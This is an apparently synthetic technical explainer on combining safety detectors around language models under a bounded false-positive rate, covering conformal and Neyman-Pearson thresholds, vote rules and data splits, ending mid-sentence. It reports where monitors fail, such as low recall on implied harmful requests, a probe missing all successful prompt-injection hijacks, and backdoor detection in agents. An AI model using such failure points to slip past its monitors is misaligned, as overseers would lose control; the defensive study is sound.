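# Combining several safety detectors under a bounded false-positive rate

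## What a bound on false positives promises

A safety detector is a component that judges whether an input (a user's request, a model's reply, or an action an AI agent is about to carry out) is unsafe, and outputs a score or a yes/no verdict. Operators of AI services often run several detectors around one model, hoping that one will catch what another misses. They must then combine the outputs into a single decision to raise an alarm or let the input through. False alarms make this harder, because each one blocks a user or takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time. Operators therefore limit the share of harmless traffic that may raise an alarm, but people use nearly the same wording for limits that mean quite different things.

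### One chat service, three detectors

A chat service built on a large language model might screen every request in three ways. A guard model, a second language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, reads the request and gives a number between 0 and 1. An activation probe, a small classifier that reads the chat model's internal computations as it processes the request, gives a number on a different scale. A rule filter, a list of hand-written patterns, gives only a yes or a no. Real services use similar combinations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that pairs a probe with a separate language-model classifier, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes work on probes that contributed to Google's deployment.

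The three detectors together form the stack, and the rule that turns their outputs into one alarm decision is the combiner.

A detector raises an alarm when its score exceeds a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that raise an alarm, and recall is the share of harmful inputs that do. In statistics, these are called the type I error rate and power. Precision is the share of alarms raised by harmful inputs, and unlike the other two, it depends on how common harmful traffic is. The false-positive budget, written α, is the highest FPR the operator accepts for the whole stack.

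### Why budgets are small

Suppose the service receives 1,000,000 benign requests and 1,000 harmful ones a day, and the stack has a recall of 80%. It raises 800 genuine alarms a day, in addition to the false alarms.

| FPR | False alarms a day | All alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 10,800 | about 7% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,800 | about 44% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 1,300 | about 62% |

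When benign requests outnumber harmful ones a thousand to one and the FPR is 1%, more than nine in ten flagged requests are false alarms. Lowering the FPR improves precision far more than better detection does, since even perfect recall would raise precision only to about 9%.

Computer intrusion detection has the same problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a site that logs a million audit records a day, of which 20 belong to real intrusions. Even a system that caught every intrusion would need an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At 1 in 1,000, only around 2% would be genuine, and Axelsson expected that by then the security officer would have learned to ignore all alarms. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complained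 that the field still had no clear idea of what a low false-alarm rate means.

Developers of chat services now work at rates well under 1%. Cunningham and colleagues ran their system in shadow mode on live requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, compared with the 0.38% Anthropic had reported for an earlier system. These figures are shares of all queries, including harmful ones, so they are not strictly FPRs. But if almost all traffic is benign, the new system's FPR cannot be much above 0.05%.

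### Three detectors at 1% do not make a 1% stack

Setting each detector to an FPR of 1% does not guarantee that the stack meets a 1% budget. If the service raises an alarm when any of its three detectors does, the FPR of the stack lies anywhere between 1% and 3%, depending on how much the detectors' false alarms overlap. If the service waits for all three to agree, the FPR is at most 1% and probably far lower, which leaves part of the budget unused that could have increased recall.

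Detectors' false alarms can overlap only slightly in practice. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set each of seven detectors to flag 1% of the same 10,000 benign prompts. The pair that missed the fewest harmful requests had a joint FPR of 1.8% when either detector could raise the alarm, close to the 2% expected if they shared no false alarms.

Detectors also don't come set to a 1% false-positive rate. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi ran five production classifiers at their default thresholds on paraphrases of harmless prompts, and they flagged between 5% and 92% of them. The prompts came from benchmarks of harmless requests that tend to set detectors off, so ordinary traffic would give lower figures. Still, the range is so wide that an operator can't infer the false-positive rate from a default threshold. The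 operator has to set the limit for the stack as a whole.

### Four promises that sound alike

The claim "This stack keeps false positives under 1%" can describe a test result, a bound that holds on average, a bound that holds with high confidence for one particular threshold, or a bound that holds separately for each group of users or topics.

A test result is the weakest of these. The operator ran the stack on benign inputs and counted the alarms. If those inputs played no part in choosing the threshold, the count gives an unbiased estimate of the false-positive rate (FPR), but the estimate is often imprecise when the allowed rate is this small. An operator who sees no false alarms in 1,000 benign prompts still cannot rule out a true FPR of 0.3%.

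The problem is worse when the operator uses the same count to choose the threshold. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 observations each and, for each one, chose the lowest threshold whose observed FPR was at most 5%. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true FPR below 5%, and five-fold cross-validation did no better. Choosing the lowest allowed threshold puts the observed FPR at or just under the limit, so sampling error leaves the true rate above the limit about as often as below it.

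An observed rate also depends on the data used to measure it. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their earlier designs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, the same designs refused 0.073% and 0.038%. The production rates were lower in this case, but an operator shouldn't count on that.

To get a bound that holds on average, the operator sets the threshold using scores from a calibration set of benign inputs that were not used in training. The bound assumes that the calibration inputs and a new benign input are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them in any way leaves their joint distribution unchanged (*Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research*, 2026). This is a weaker condition than independent draws from one fixed source, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations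 of Conformal Prediction*. For example, cards from a shuffled deck are exchangeable even though each card dealt changes the odds for the next.

A small case shows how the assumption yields a bound. Suppose the operator has 99 benign calibration inputs and raises an alarm on anything that scores higher than all of them. A new benign input is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the joint ranking, so it comes out on top with a probability of 1% (or less, if scores can tie). This argument needs no assumption about how good the detector is or how its scores are distributed. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, write the general form of this guarantee as

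$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{cal}}\big[\text{FPR}(\hat{t})\big] \le \alpha,$$

where $\hat{t}$ is the threshold that the operator derives from the calibration set and the average runs over all the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn.

The bound is an average over calibration sets, but the operator has only one calibration set. Imagine a thousand operators who each follow the recipe with 99 independent benign inputs of their own. Their true FPRs average 1%, but about 370 of them end up above 1% and about 50 above 3%, and none of them can tell from the bound whether they are in either group. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) make the same point in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. They note that an average guarantee holds across many researchers with different data sets, which is little help to one researcher with an unlucky set. More calibration data reduces the problem.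 With 10,000 inputs, nearly all operators who aim at 1% get a true FPR between about 0.8% and 1.2%, although close to half of them are still above 1%.

A high-confidence bound deals with the unlucky draw directly:

$$\Pr_{\text{cal}}\big(\text{FPR}(\hat{t}) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here δ is a small number that the operator chooses, often 5%. With δ = 5%, at least 95% of the calibration sets the operator might have drawn give a threshold whose true FPR is within the budget. The operator takes this risk once, when drawing the calibration set, rather than every day. If the draw is a bad one, the threshold stays too loose until somebody recalibrates.

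Under the rule "alarm above every calibration score", a 1% bound that holds with 95% confidence needs 299 benign inputs, whereas 99 were enough for the bound to hold on average. With 299 inputs, the true FPR averages only about 0.33%, so two thirds of the allowed rate typically goes unused and some recall is lost. A larger calibration set lets the operator use a less wasteful rule, but Schirmer and colleagues note that, in general, this confidence requires a stricter threshold and usually more data.

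The high-confidence bound also needs more than exchangeability. Bates and colleagues require the calibration inputs to be independent of one another, and Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, makes the same point about probes that monitor AI agents. Ten thousand calibration requests from fifty heavy users are not ten thousand independent draws, and a bound calculated as if they were overstates its confidence level. This bound is still the one worth having for an operator who has one stack and will use one threshold, provided that the calibration set meets the bound's assumptions.

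None of the bounds so far limits the FPR for any particular kind of user. A bound within each group requires

$$\Pr(\text{alarm} \mid \text{benign, group } g) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every group } g$$

on a list that the operator fixes in advance. Such a bound can itself hold on average or with high confidence. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) develops a method for guarantees of this kind and contrasts it with the standard split-sample procedure, which is valid only for the population as a whole.

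A stack's overall FPR can be much lower than its FPR on one kind of benign traffic. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for detecting cyber-attack requests had an FPR of 0.7% on short, ordinary coding prompts, 6.71% on short, harmless questions about security, and 11.48% on harmless multi-turn conversations about security. If 95% of a service's benign traffic looked like the ordinary prompts and 5% like the short security questions, the overall FPR would be almost exactly 1%. The operator could truthfully report a 1% FPR for the stack, even though people with security questions would set off false alarms nearly ten times as often as everyone else and account for a third of all false alarms.

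Kramár and colleagues deliberately accepted this imbalance. When they chose the threshold, they weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as those on security questions, reasoning that a service should almost never flag the former but may occasionally flag the latter. That seems reasonable for a general-purpose assistant but would be a poor choice for a product aimed at security engineers. An operator who wants to bound the rate within groups also needs enough calibration data in each group. Gao declined to claim such control in an experiment on AI agents because several task groups had too few cases.

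### No promise about recall

All of these statements concern only benign inputs. A program that flags 1% of requests at random satisfies a 1% bound on average, with high confidence and within every group, but its recall is also 1%. A program that never flags anything has a false-positive rate of zero and a recall of zero. Tong and colleagues say that their method has no theoretical result about missed detections, because they assume nothing about how the data arise.

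Real detectors with the same FPR can differ greatly in recall. Karne tested the seven detectors on 647 harmful requests, each worded in several ways with the same intent. When the wording stated the aim bluntly, recall ranged from 76% to 99%. When it only implied the aim, recall ranged from 15% for Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, to 59% for gpt-oss-safeguard, one from OpenAI. The thresholds stayed fixed, and the FPR on the benign prompts was 1% throughout. Schirmer and colleagues found a similar difference between two harmful-content data sets. False-alarm rates stayed under control on both, but recall was close to 100% on the one the detector was specifically trained for and below 80% on the other.

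Good average performance doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch attacks at a low false-positive rate either. Gao tested a probe on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in a tool's output tries to hijack an AI agent. The probe ranked a random harmful attempt above a random harmless one about 92% of the time, which most papers would report as a success. At the threshold chosen for a 5% false-positive budget, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the hijack worked. Gao labels the evidence insufficient because the plan called for at least 40 such cases, but catching none of 38 makes a decent recall unlikely.

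### The order of the work

An operator therefore has to set the false-positive budget first and define what counts as one input, since an FPR per message differs from an FPR per conversation. The operator then chooses the combining rule, and sets the threshold only after that, because the bound must apply to the alarms that the whole stack raises. Once the threshold is set, the operator can measure how much the extra detectors help by comparing the stack's recall with that of the best single detector at the same FPR.

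The last task, monitoring benign traffic, has to continue indefinitely because all of these bounds assume that new benign inputs resemble the calibration inputs. In Gao's AgentDojo experiment, the two sets differed too much, and thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave rates between 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases.

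## Setting the alarm threshold on benign data

The combiner can reduce the outputs of any stack of detectors to one score per input, with higher scores meaning more suspicion. The combined score might be a weighted sum of three detector scores or a count of the detectors that raised an alarm. The operator then sets a single threshold on the combined score. The guarantees below require only that the operator fixed the formula for this score before looking at the calibration set.

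### Why the 99th percentile is slightly too low

Suppose the operator has 1,000 benign calibration inputs and an FPR limit of 1%. Setting the threshold at the 990th smallest score leaves ten scores above it, for an observed FPR of 1%. But the true FPR averages 11/1,001, or about 1.1%, because a new benign input's score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,001 gaps around the sorted calibration scores (counting both ends), and 11 of those gaps lie above the threshold.

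The split-conformal rule corrects for this. The operator sorts the n calibration scores and uses the k-th smallest as the threshold, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 1,000 and α = 1%, k is 991, so nine scores lie above the threshold instead of ten. (Flagging every input whose conformal p-value is at most α gives exactly the same alarms.)

The proof takes a few lines. Add the new benign input's score to the n calibration scores and sort all n + 1 together. The new score exceeds the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when it exceeds the k-th smallest score in the longer list, because both statements mean that at least k calibration scores lie below it. At most n + 1 − k scores in the longer list can exceed its k-th smallest. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so

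$$\Pr(\text{false alarm}) \le \frac{n+1-k}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

With a 1% false-positive budget and fewer than 99 calibration inputs, k is larger than n, so no calibration score is high enough to serve as the threshold. The operator can then guarantee the 1% bound only by never raising an alarm.

### How far a single threshold can miss

This bound is an average over calibration sets. If the inputs are independent and the scores have no ties, the spread around the average follows an exact law. Replace each calibration score with the share of benign traffic that scores above it. These shares behave like n random numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and the true FPR at the 991st smallest score is the tenth smallest of them. It follows a standard distribution, Beta(10, 991), or in general

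$$\text{FPR}(T_{(k)}) \sim \text{Beta}(n+1-k,\; k),$$

where $T_{(k)}$ is the k-th smallest calibration score.

The mean of Beta(10, 991) is just under 1%, but the middle 95% of the distribution runs from roughly 0.5% to 1.7%. For the service with a million benign requests a day, that range is roughly 5,000 to 17,000 daily false alarms. About 46% of operators who follow the rule with 1,000 inputs end up with a false-positive rate above 1%.

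Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) reject average control for this reason in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* when one kind of error is serious. They worked on screening molecules for toxicity and similar properties, where the serious error is passing a harmful compound as safe. Neural networks used without calibration exceeded the target error rate in 70–90% of repeated experiments, even when their overall accuracy was high.

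### The Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm

To get a bound that holds with high confidence, the operator has to set the threshold higher. Tong and colleagues worked out how much higher. They call their method an umbrella algorithm because it works with any classifier that outputs a score, and it has six steps:

1. Split the benign data at random into two halves.
2. Train the scoring function on the first half and all the harmful examples.
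3. Score the n benign inputs in the second half and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. For each rank k, compute v(k), the largest possible chance that a threshold at the k-th smallest score has a true FPR above α.
5. Take the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ.
6. Raise an alarm on any new input that scores above the k-th smallest calibration score.

Step 5 takes the smallest such k because a lower threshold gives higher recall. The formula for step 4 is

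$$v(k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} (1-\alpha)^j \alpha^{n-j}.$$

This is the probability of at least k successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability 1 − α. The ideal threshold is the score that exactly a share α of benign traffic exceeds. The operator's threshold is too loose only if it falls below the ideal threshold, which requires at least k of the n calibration scores to fall below the ideal threshold too. Each calibration score does so with probability 1 − α.

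With n = 1,000, α = 1% and δ = 5%, v(995) is 6.6% and v(996) is 2.9%, so the algorithm picks the 996th smallest score, which leaves four calibration scores above it. An operator who wants to be 95% sure of a true FPR below 1% can therefore accept an observed FPR of at most 0.4%.

Different splits of the data give slightly different classifiers, so Tong and colleagues also let the user repeat the procedure over several random splits and take a majority vote. Their theorem covers only a single split, but in their simulations the vote kept the FPR under control and made missed detections fewer and less variable.

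### How many benign inputs are enough

The table compares the two rules for α = 1%, with δ = 5% for the umbrella algorithm.

| Calibration inputs | Split-conformal: scores above threshold | Split-conformal: chance of exceeding 1% | Umbrella: scores above threshold | Umbrella: average true FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 2 | 42% | 0 | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 46% | 4 | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 99 | 49% | 83 | 0.84% |
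| 100,000 | 999 | about 50% | about 950 | 0.95% |

With 1,000 benign calibration inputs, staying within the false-positive budget with high confidence means leaving half of it unused. With 10,000, about a sixth goes unused, which seems reasonable for a threshold that may stay in place for months. Under the split-conformal rule, the chance of exceeding the budget approaches 50% as the calibration set grows, although the excess gets smaller.

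The first row is the smallest set for which the umbrella algorithm works at all. Even the highest calibration score is too low a threshold unless (1 − α)ⁿ is at most δ, which means

$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

For δ = 5%, this gives a minimum of 299 benign inputs for a 1% budget, 2,995 for 0.1% and 5,990 for 0.05%. An operator with exactly 2,995 inputs and a 0.1% budget gets an average FPR of about 0.03%, and a single unusual calibration input can determine the threshold.

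When benign data are scarcer than that, the operator can assume a shape for the score distribution. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, started from a lung cancer data set with 31 patients in the class they wanted to protect, fewer than the 59 that α = δ = 5% requires. They modelled the data in each class as normally distributed and calculated the threshold from the fitted curve, which removes the minimum sample size. This is risky for safety detectors, because a guard model's scores tend to pile up near 0 and 1, and a curve that fits most of the benign scores can still be badly wrong about the top 0.1%. Collecting a few thousand more benign inputs usually takes little work by comparison.

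### Four separate sets of data

An operator who trains detectors, combines them and reports an FPR needs four sets of benign inputs: one to train the detectors, one to fit the combiner, one to set the threshold (the calibration set) and one to test the result. The first two sets also need harmful examples. The calibration set has to be separate because a trained model usually gives lower suspicion scores to benign inputs it was trained on than to new ones, so a threshold set on its training inputs would be too low for new inputs.

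*IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) divides its data this way to detect backdoors in AI agents that operate a computer through its screen. A backdoor here is hidden behaviour trained into a model and set off by a visual trigger on the screen. The combined score uses two measurements: how little the agent's internal state changes when the instruction changes, and how much it changes when part of the screen is blurred. Either can raise the score, but only on steps that an initial check flags as having unusual internal states. All other steps score minus infinity.

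The clean data was split by app into four parts, so no app's screens appeared in more than one part. About 38% of the data was used to describe normal internal states, 20% to fit the two measurements and the first screen, 19% to set the alarm threshold, and the rest to measure the FPR.

With a 1% target and 20 random redraws of the split, the pooled FPR was between 0.6% and 0.8% for agents with five kinds of backdoor. The worst single draw gave 2.3%, or seven false alarms on 298 clean steps. Some of the excess is counting noise, since a detector with a true FPR of exactly 1% would produce seven or more alarms in about one of thirty such tests. The rest can come from the calibration draw. Kou and colleagues state that their guarantee holds on average over draws, not for each one.

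If an operator sees too many false alarms on the test set and raises the threshold, the test set becomes calibration data, and the operator needs new inputs for an unbiased estimate. Kou and colleagues had a similar problem with recall because they chose their formula after seeing results on all five kinds of backdoor. They then fixed the formula and tested it on two backdoored models they had not used to design it. The FPR was 0.9% on the first and 0.8% on the second, and recall was 97.5% and 88.3%. On each model, a different simpler score had higher recall than the formula but did badly on the other model.

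### Picking the best of many combinations

Operators usually consider more than one combiner. Suppose an operator tries 20 weightings of the three detectors, sets a threshold for each on the same calibration set, and keeps the one with the highest recall on some harmful examples. The guarantee holds for each threshold alone but not for the one selected, because a threshold that is too low by chance raises both recall and the FPR, so the selection favours thresholds whose guarantees have failed. If each of the 20 thresholds had a 5% chance of being too loose and they failed independently, the chance that at least one was too loose would be 64%. Similar weightings tend to fail together, so the real chance is probably lower, but the operator doesn't know by how much.

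Tong and colleagues suggest running their algorithm with several classification methods and keeping the one that performs best at the chosen α. This procedure doesn't adjust for the number of methods tried, but either of two fixes will add that adjustment.

The first is to pick the winner on one part of the benign data and set its threshold on another part that had no role in the choice. The guarantee then holds at the full δ, however many candidates there were. The second is to divide δ by the number of candidates and set every threshold at this stricter level. With m candidates, the chance that at least one threshold is too loose is at most the sum of the individual chances, or m × δ/m = δ, so the guarantee holds whichever candidate wins.

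Dividing δ among the candidates makes each threshold much more conservative when data are scarce. With 20 candidates and δ = 5%, each threshold must meet a level of 0.25%. The minimum calibration set for a 1% FPR limit grows from 299 inputs to 597, and with 1,000 inputs, only one score can lie above the threshold instead of four. With 2,000 inputs, the two repairs give similar results. Using half the data for selection gives an average FPR of 0.50%, and dividing δ gives 0.45%.

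The fresh split is the better default because it also covers the average bound and doesn't require an accurate count of candidates. Operators tend to forget variants they discarded early, and a combiner with continuously adjustable weights has infinitely many candidates.

Choosing the FPR budget after seeing the calibration results is the same mistake, because it is also a search over thresholds. An operator might, for example, notice that recall jumps at an FPR of 1.3% and then decide that 1.3% is acceptable. Bates and colleagues derive an upper limit on the FPR that holds at every threshold simultaneously with probability 1 − δ, so the operator can safely choose a threshold after seeing the results. This limit is somewhat looser at any one threshold than a limit derived for that threshold alone.

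### Tied scores and near-copies

Scores that take only a few values leave part of the false-positive budget unused. Suppose the combined score is the number of detectors, out of three, that raise an alarm. Among 1,000 calibration inputs, 970 score 0, 26 score 1 and four score 2 or more. With a 1% budget, the split-conformal threshold is the 991st smallest score, which is 1. The rule therefore flags only inputs that score 2 or 3, for an FPR of about 0.4%, less than half the budget. Flagging inputs that score 1 as well would raise the FPR to about 3% and break the bound, so the rule must flag only scores strictly above the threshold.

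In the worst case, the detector never raises an alarm. Kou and colleagues found this with two of the methods they compared with their own, because the scores took only a few discrete values and tied at the threshold. The operator can break ties with a small random number, which uses the whole false-positive budget but may flag a request on one attempt and pass it on the next. A better tie-breaker is a continuous score from one of the detectors, such as the probe, which may also indicate which of the tied inputs is more suspicious. Either way, the operator must apply the same tie-breaking to the calibration inputs.

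Near-copies are a worse problem than ties because they invalidate the false-positive bound, whereas ties only leave some of the allowed false positives unused. Suppose the 1,000 calibration rows are 100 different prompts, each with ten near-identical copies. The umbrella algorithm still picks the 996th smallest score, which now comes from the highest-scoring prompt. With only 100 independent prompts, the chance that this threshold flags more than 1% of benign traffic is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, although the operator believes it is at most 5%.

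The remedy is to keep one input per user, template or conversation and to count those when choosing k. The bound then covers the FPR per user, template or conversation, rather than per request. If a popular template makes up a fifth of live traffic and the stack flags it, the FPR per request will be far above the FPR per template. Near-copies that fall on both sides of the split between calibration and test data also make test results look better than they should. Kou and colleagues had 6,255 pooled test rows, but only 1,526 were distinct because their 20 splits redrew the same data. They therefore calculated their uncertainty by resampling whole apps. Every pooled rate was below 1%, but the upper end of the 95% interval was above 1% for three of the five kinds of backdoor.

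### Harmful inputs in the benign pool

Calibration data often come from live traffic, which nobody has labelled perfectly. In the service with a thousand benign requests for each harmful one, 10,000 unfiltered requests contain about ten harmful ones. With a false-positive budget of 0.1%, the split-conformal rule leaves nine calibration scores above the threshold. If the detectors work well, most of those nine scores come from harmful requests.

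Setting the threshold on benign data that includes mislabelled harmful inputs keeps the false-positive rate within its bound but lowers recall. In *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021) simulated a pool in which 15% of the inputs labelled benign were really harmful. Benign scores averaged 0 and harmful scores averaged 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold that flags 5% of this mixed pool flags only about 0.6% of truly benign inputs. Recall is about 30%, compared with 64% at the threshold a clean pool would give.

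They then worked out how to recover the lost recall. Let m₀ be the share of truly benign inputs among those labelled benign, and m₁ the share of truly benign inputs among those labelled harmful. For a threshold t, let F̃₀(t) and F̃₁(t) be the shares of the two labelled pools that score at or below t. If the mislabelled inputs in each pool are typical of their true class, the FPR measured on the benign pool is too high by

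$$D(t) = \frac{1-m_0}{m_0-m_1}\big(\tilde F_0(t) - \tilde F_1(t)\big).$$

The adjusted algorithm estimates D(t) on a further split of the data, sets negative estimates to zero, and subtracts the result from the umbrella algorithm's upper limit on the FPR. It then picks the lowest threshold at which the reduced limit is at most α. Suppose 0.5% of the benign pool is harmful, the harmful pool is clean, and 99% of the benign pool and 20% of the harmful pool score below the threshold. Then D is about 0.4 percentage points, so the operator with a 1% budget can accept a limit of 1.4% on the contaminated benign pool.

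The operator has to assume less contamination than there is. Yao and colleagues found that even unbiased estimates of m₀ and m₁ did not give high-probability control of the FPR, because such estimates are too high about half the time, and an overestimate lowers the threshold too far. They rely on domain experts to supply a safe lower limit on the contamination.

Assuming that the mislabelled inputs are typical causes a further problem with safety data. Harmful requests stay in a benign pool mostly because a reviewer or another guard model missed them, so they are likely to be subtle and to score lower than ordinary harmful requests. They inflate the measured FPR less than the formula assumes, so the correction overshoots. Reading the highest-scoring calibration inputs by hand looks like a better first step. With 10,000 inputs and a 1% budget, only about a hundred lie above the threshold.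 The reviewer should judge each one on its content alone, because removing a benign request just for its high score would make the threshold too low.

### A bound tested on images

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) checked a split-conformal bound directly in *RPP*. Their detector looks for poisoned training images, which carry a planted trigger that teaches a model to assign them to a class the attacker chose. It adds random noise to an image and measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change. The probabilities change little for poisoned images, so here low scores raise the alarm.

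The check used 1,000 clean images that had been set aside, with 100 to 600 drawn for calibration and the rest used to measure the FPR. Each setting was repeated 300 times. With α = 5%, the reported FPRs were between 4.0% and 5.5%. The stated limit, α + 1/(n+1), falls from 6.0% with 100 calibration images to 5.2% with 600. It is slightly above α because of how the rule rounds. With 100 calibration images, the rule flags anything at or below the sixth-lowest calibration score, and a new clean image has a 6 in 101 chance of scoring that low.

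All the reported rates are within the limit, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Lin and colleagues describe the figures as 95th percentiles over the 300 repeats. With 100 calibration images, the 95th percentile of the exact distribution is near 10%, so figures around 5% look more like averages. They also state their theorem's limit for whichever calibration set the user has, but exchangeability supports it only as an average over sets.

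In the main experiments, also with α = 5% and 100 calibration images, FPRs reached 23.9%, 29.6%, 31.2% and 24.6% on four image collections. An unlucky calibration draw almost never produces rates that high. A likelier cause is that the model had trained on the images under inspection but not on the calibration images. Its predictions would be steadier under noise for images it had trained on, and the detector treats that steadiness as a sign of poisoning. In the successful check, the calibration and test images came from the same pool of clean images, so the model had treated both alike.

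## Counting alarms: any, all or a majority

Operators can't always merge detector outputs into one score, because rule filters return only a verdict and a vendor's guard model may do the same. The simplest combiner counts alarms and flags an input when at least k of the m detectors flag it. Setting k = 1 gives the any-alarm rule, k = m gives the all-alarm rule, and the values in between include the majority vote. For a given k, the stack's FPR depends on each detector's own FPR (written r, to distinguish it from the budget α) and on how often the detectors flag the same harmless inputs.

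### Three detectors at 1%

If the detectors err independently, the number of false alarms on a benign input follows a binomial distribution, so

$$\text{FPR}_{k\text{-of-}m} = \sum_{j=k}^{m} \binom{m}{j} r^j (1-r)^{m-j}.$$

If m detectors each have false-positive rate r and their false alarms are independent, the combined false-positive rate is 1 − (1 − r)ᵐ for the any-alarm rule and rᵐ for the all-alarm rule. Independence means that a false alarm from one detector on a request doesn't change the chance of a false alarm from another. Safety detectors' false alarms are rarely independent. For example, the same few words in a harmless question about mixing cleaning products may trigger both a guard model and a rule filter.

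The table gives the stack's FPR for three detectors with r = 1%, first assuming independence and then as the full range possible under any pattern of overlap.

| Rule | Independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of three | 2.97% | 1% | 3% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0% | 1.5% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 0% | 1% |

The 3% comes from the union bound: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. The any-alarm rule reaches 3% when no two detectors flag the same benign input. The all-alarm rule can't exceed 1%, because it flags only inputs that every detector flags.

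The 1.5% follows from counting. In a million benign requests, the three detectors raise 30,000 false alarms between them. Each false alarm of a two-of-three stack uses up at least two of those, so the stack can raise at most 15,000. In general,

$$\text{FPR}_{k\text{-of-}m} \le \frac{mr}{k}.$$

Gasparin and Ramdas (2024), in *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote*, prove the same bound for a different problem. They merge several confidence intervals or prediction sets by keeping the values that more than half of the sets contain. A set that misses the true value corresponds to a false alarm. With an odd number m of sets, the bound is 2m/(m + 1) times the individual error rate, which approaches twice that rate as m grows.

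They also describe a case that reaches the bound. Suppose 0.5% of benign requests set off only the guard model and the probe, another 0.5% only the guard model and the rule filter, and another 0.5% only the probe and the rule filter. Each detector flags 1% of benign requests but the majority vote flags 1.5%, so a vote can raise more false alarms than any of its detectors. Real traffic is unlikely to divide this neatly, and Gasparin and Ramdas expect interchangeable sets to have a merged error rate closer to the individual rate than to twice it.

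The dependence assumption matters enormously when an operator works backwards from the budget. To keep a two-of-three vote within 1% whatever the overlap, each detector must run at 0.67% or less. This is a case of a rule that *Combining p-values via averaging* (2012) credits to Rüger, who extended the union-bound correction from the smallest p-value to the k-th smallest. If the detectors were independent, each could run at about 5.9%. *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) allows a limit of

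$$r \le \left(\alpha \Big/ \tbinom{m}{k}\right)^{1/k},$$

or 5.8% here, under a condition called weak negative dependence, which roughly requires that detectors raise false alarms together no more often than independent ones would. That is almost nine times the limit without assumptions. But detectors that react to the same alarming words violate the condition, so an operator shouldn't use the looser limit without evidence from benign traffic.

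### Splitting the budget

Under the any-alarm rule, running each of the m detectors at a false-positive rate of α/m keeps the combined rate at or below α, by the union bound. This is the Bonferroni correction. With three detectors and a combined limit of 1%, each runs at 0.333%.

The Šidák correction instead solves the independence formula for r, which gives

$$r = 1-(1-\alpha)^{1/m},$$

or 0.334% for three detectors. The difference is about 11 extra false alarms per detector in a million benign requests. Even if the detectors' false alarms never coincided, three Šidák thresholds would give the stack an FPR of only 1.003%. At budgets this small the choice hardly matters, so the operator may as well use Bonferroni and make no assumption about overlap.

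The shares don't have to be equal. *Permutation Tests for Equality of Distributions of Functional Data* (2018) combines two statistical tests run at error rates of 4% and 1%, so the chance of at least one false rejection lies between 4% and 5%. Unequal shares suit the chat service with three detectors, because its rule filter has no threshold to adjust. If the filter flags 0.2% of benign traffic, 0.8% is left for the guard model and the probe. Because the 0.2% is an estimate, the operator should subtract an upper confidence limit for the filter's FPR instead. The larger share should go to the detector whose recall rises faster as its threshold falls. The operator has to choose the split on data outside the calibration set, as with any choice among combiners.

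Splitting α also requires more calibration data. A high-confidence bound on the stack requires all three thresholds to meet their false-positive limits at once, so the operator has to divide δ as well. With α = 1% and δ = 5% for the whole stack, the smallest workable calibration set grows from 299 benign inputs to 1,227.

### Calibrating the largest score

A fixed split wastes budget whenever false alarms overlap. If three detectors flagged the same 0.33% of benign inputs, the stack's FPR would be 0.33%, and two thirds of the budget would go unused.

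An operator who has scores rather than verdicts can recover this slack. They put the scores on a common scale, take the largest one for each input, and set a single threshold on it with the split-conformal rule. At least one detector exceeds the threshold exactly when the largest score does. The largest score is a single number per input, so the guarantee for one score covers the whole stack. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) gives this proof for chains of language-processing models, where a system should accept an output only if the error score at every stage is low enough.

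Kotte's experiments support the method less well than the proof does. With a 10% budget for errors at any stage, thresholding the largest score gave a joint error rate of 3.6%, compared with 6.6% for Bonferroni. Kotte presents this as an advantage, but in an alarm stack it would leave more of the budget unused, which is the problem the method should solve. With a 20% budget, the error rate was 23.4%. The calibration and test sentences may have differed, since coverage for one stage calibrated alone was 86% on the actual split but averaged the target of 90% when Kotte pooled and reshuffled the data.

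The common scale matters because raw scores aren't comparable. If a probe's scores run from −10 to 10 and a guard model's from 0 to 1, the largest score will nearly always be the probe's whenever it is above 1, and the guard model will have almost no say. Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Rank*, replace scores with ranks:

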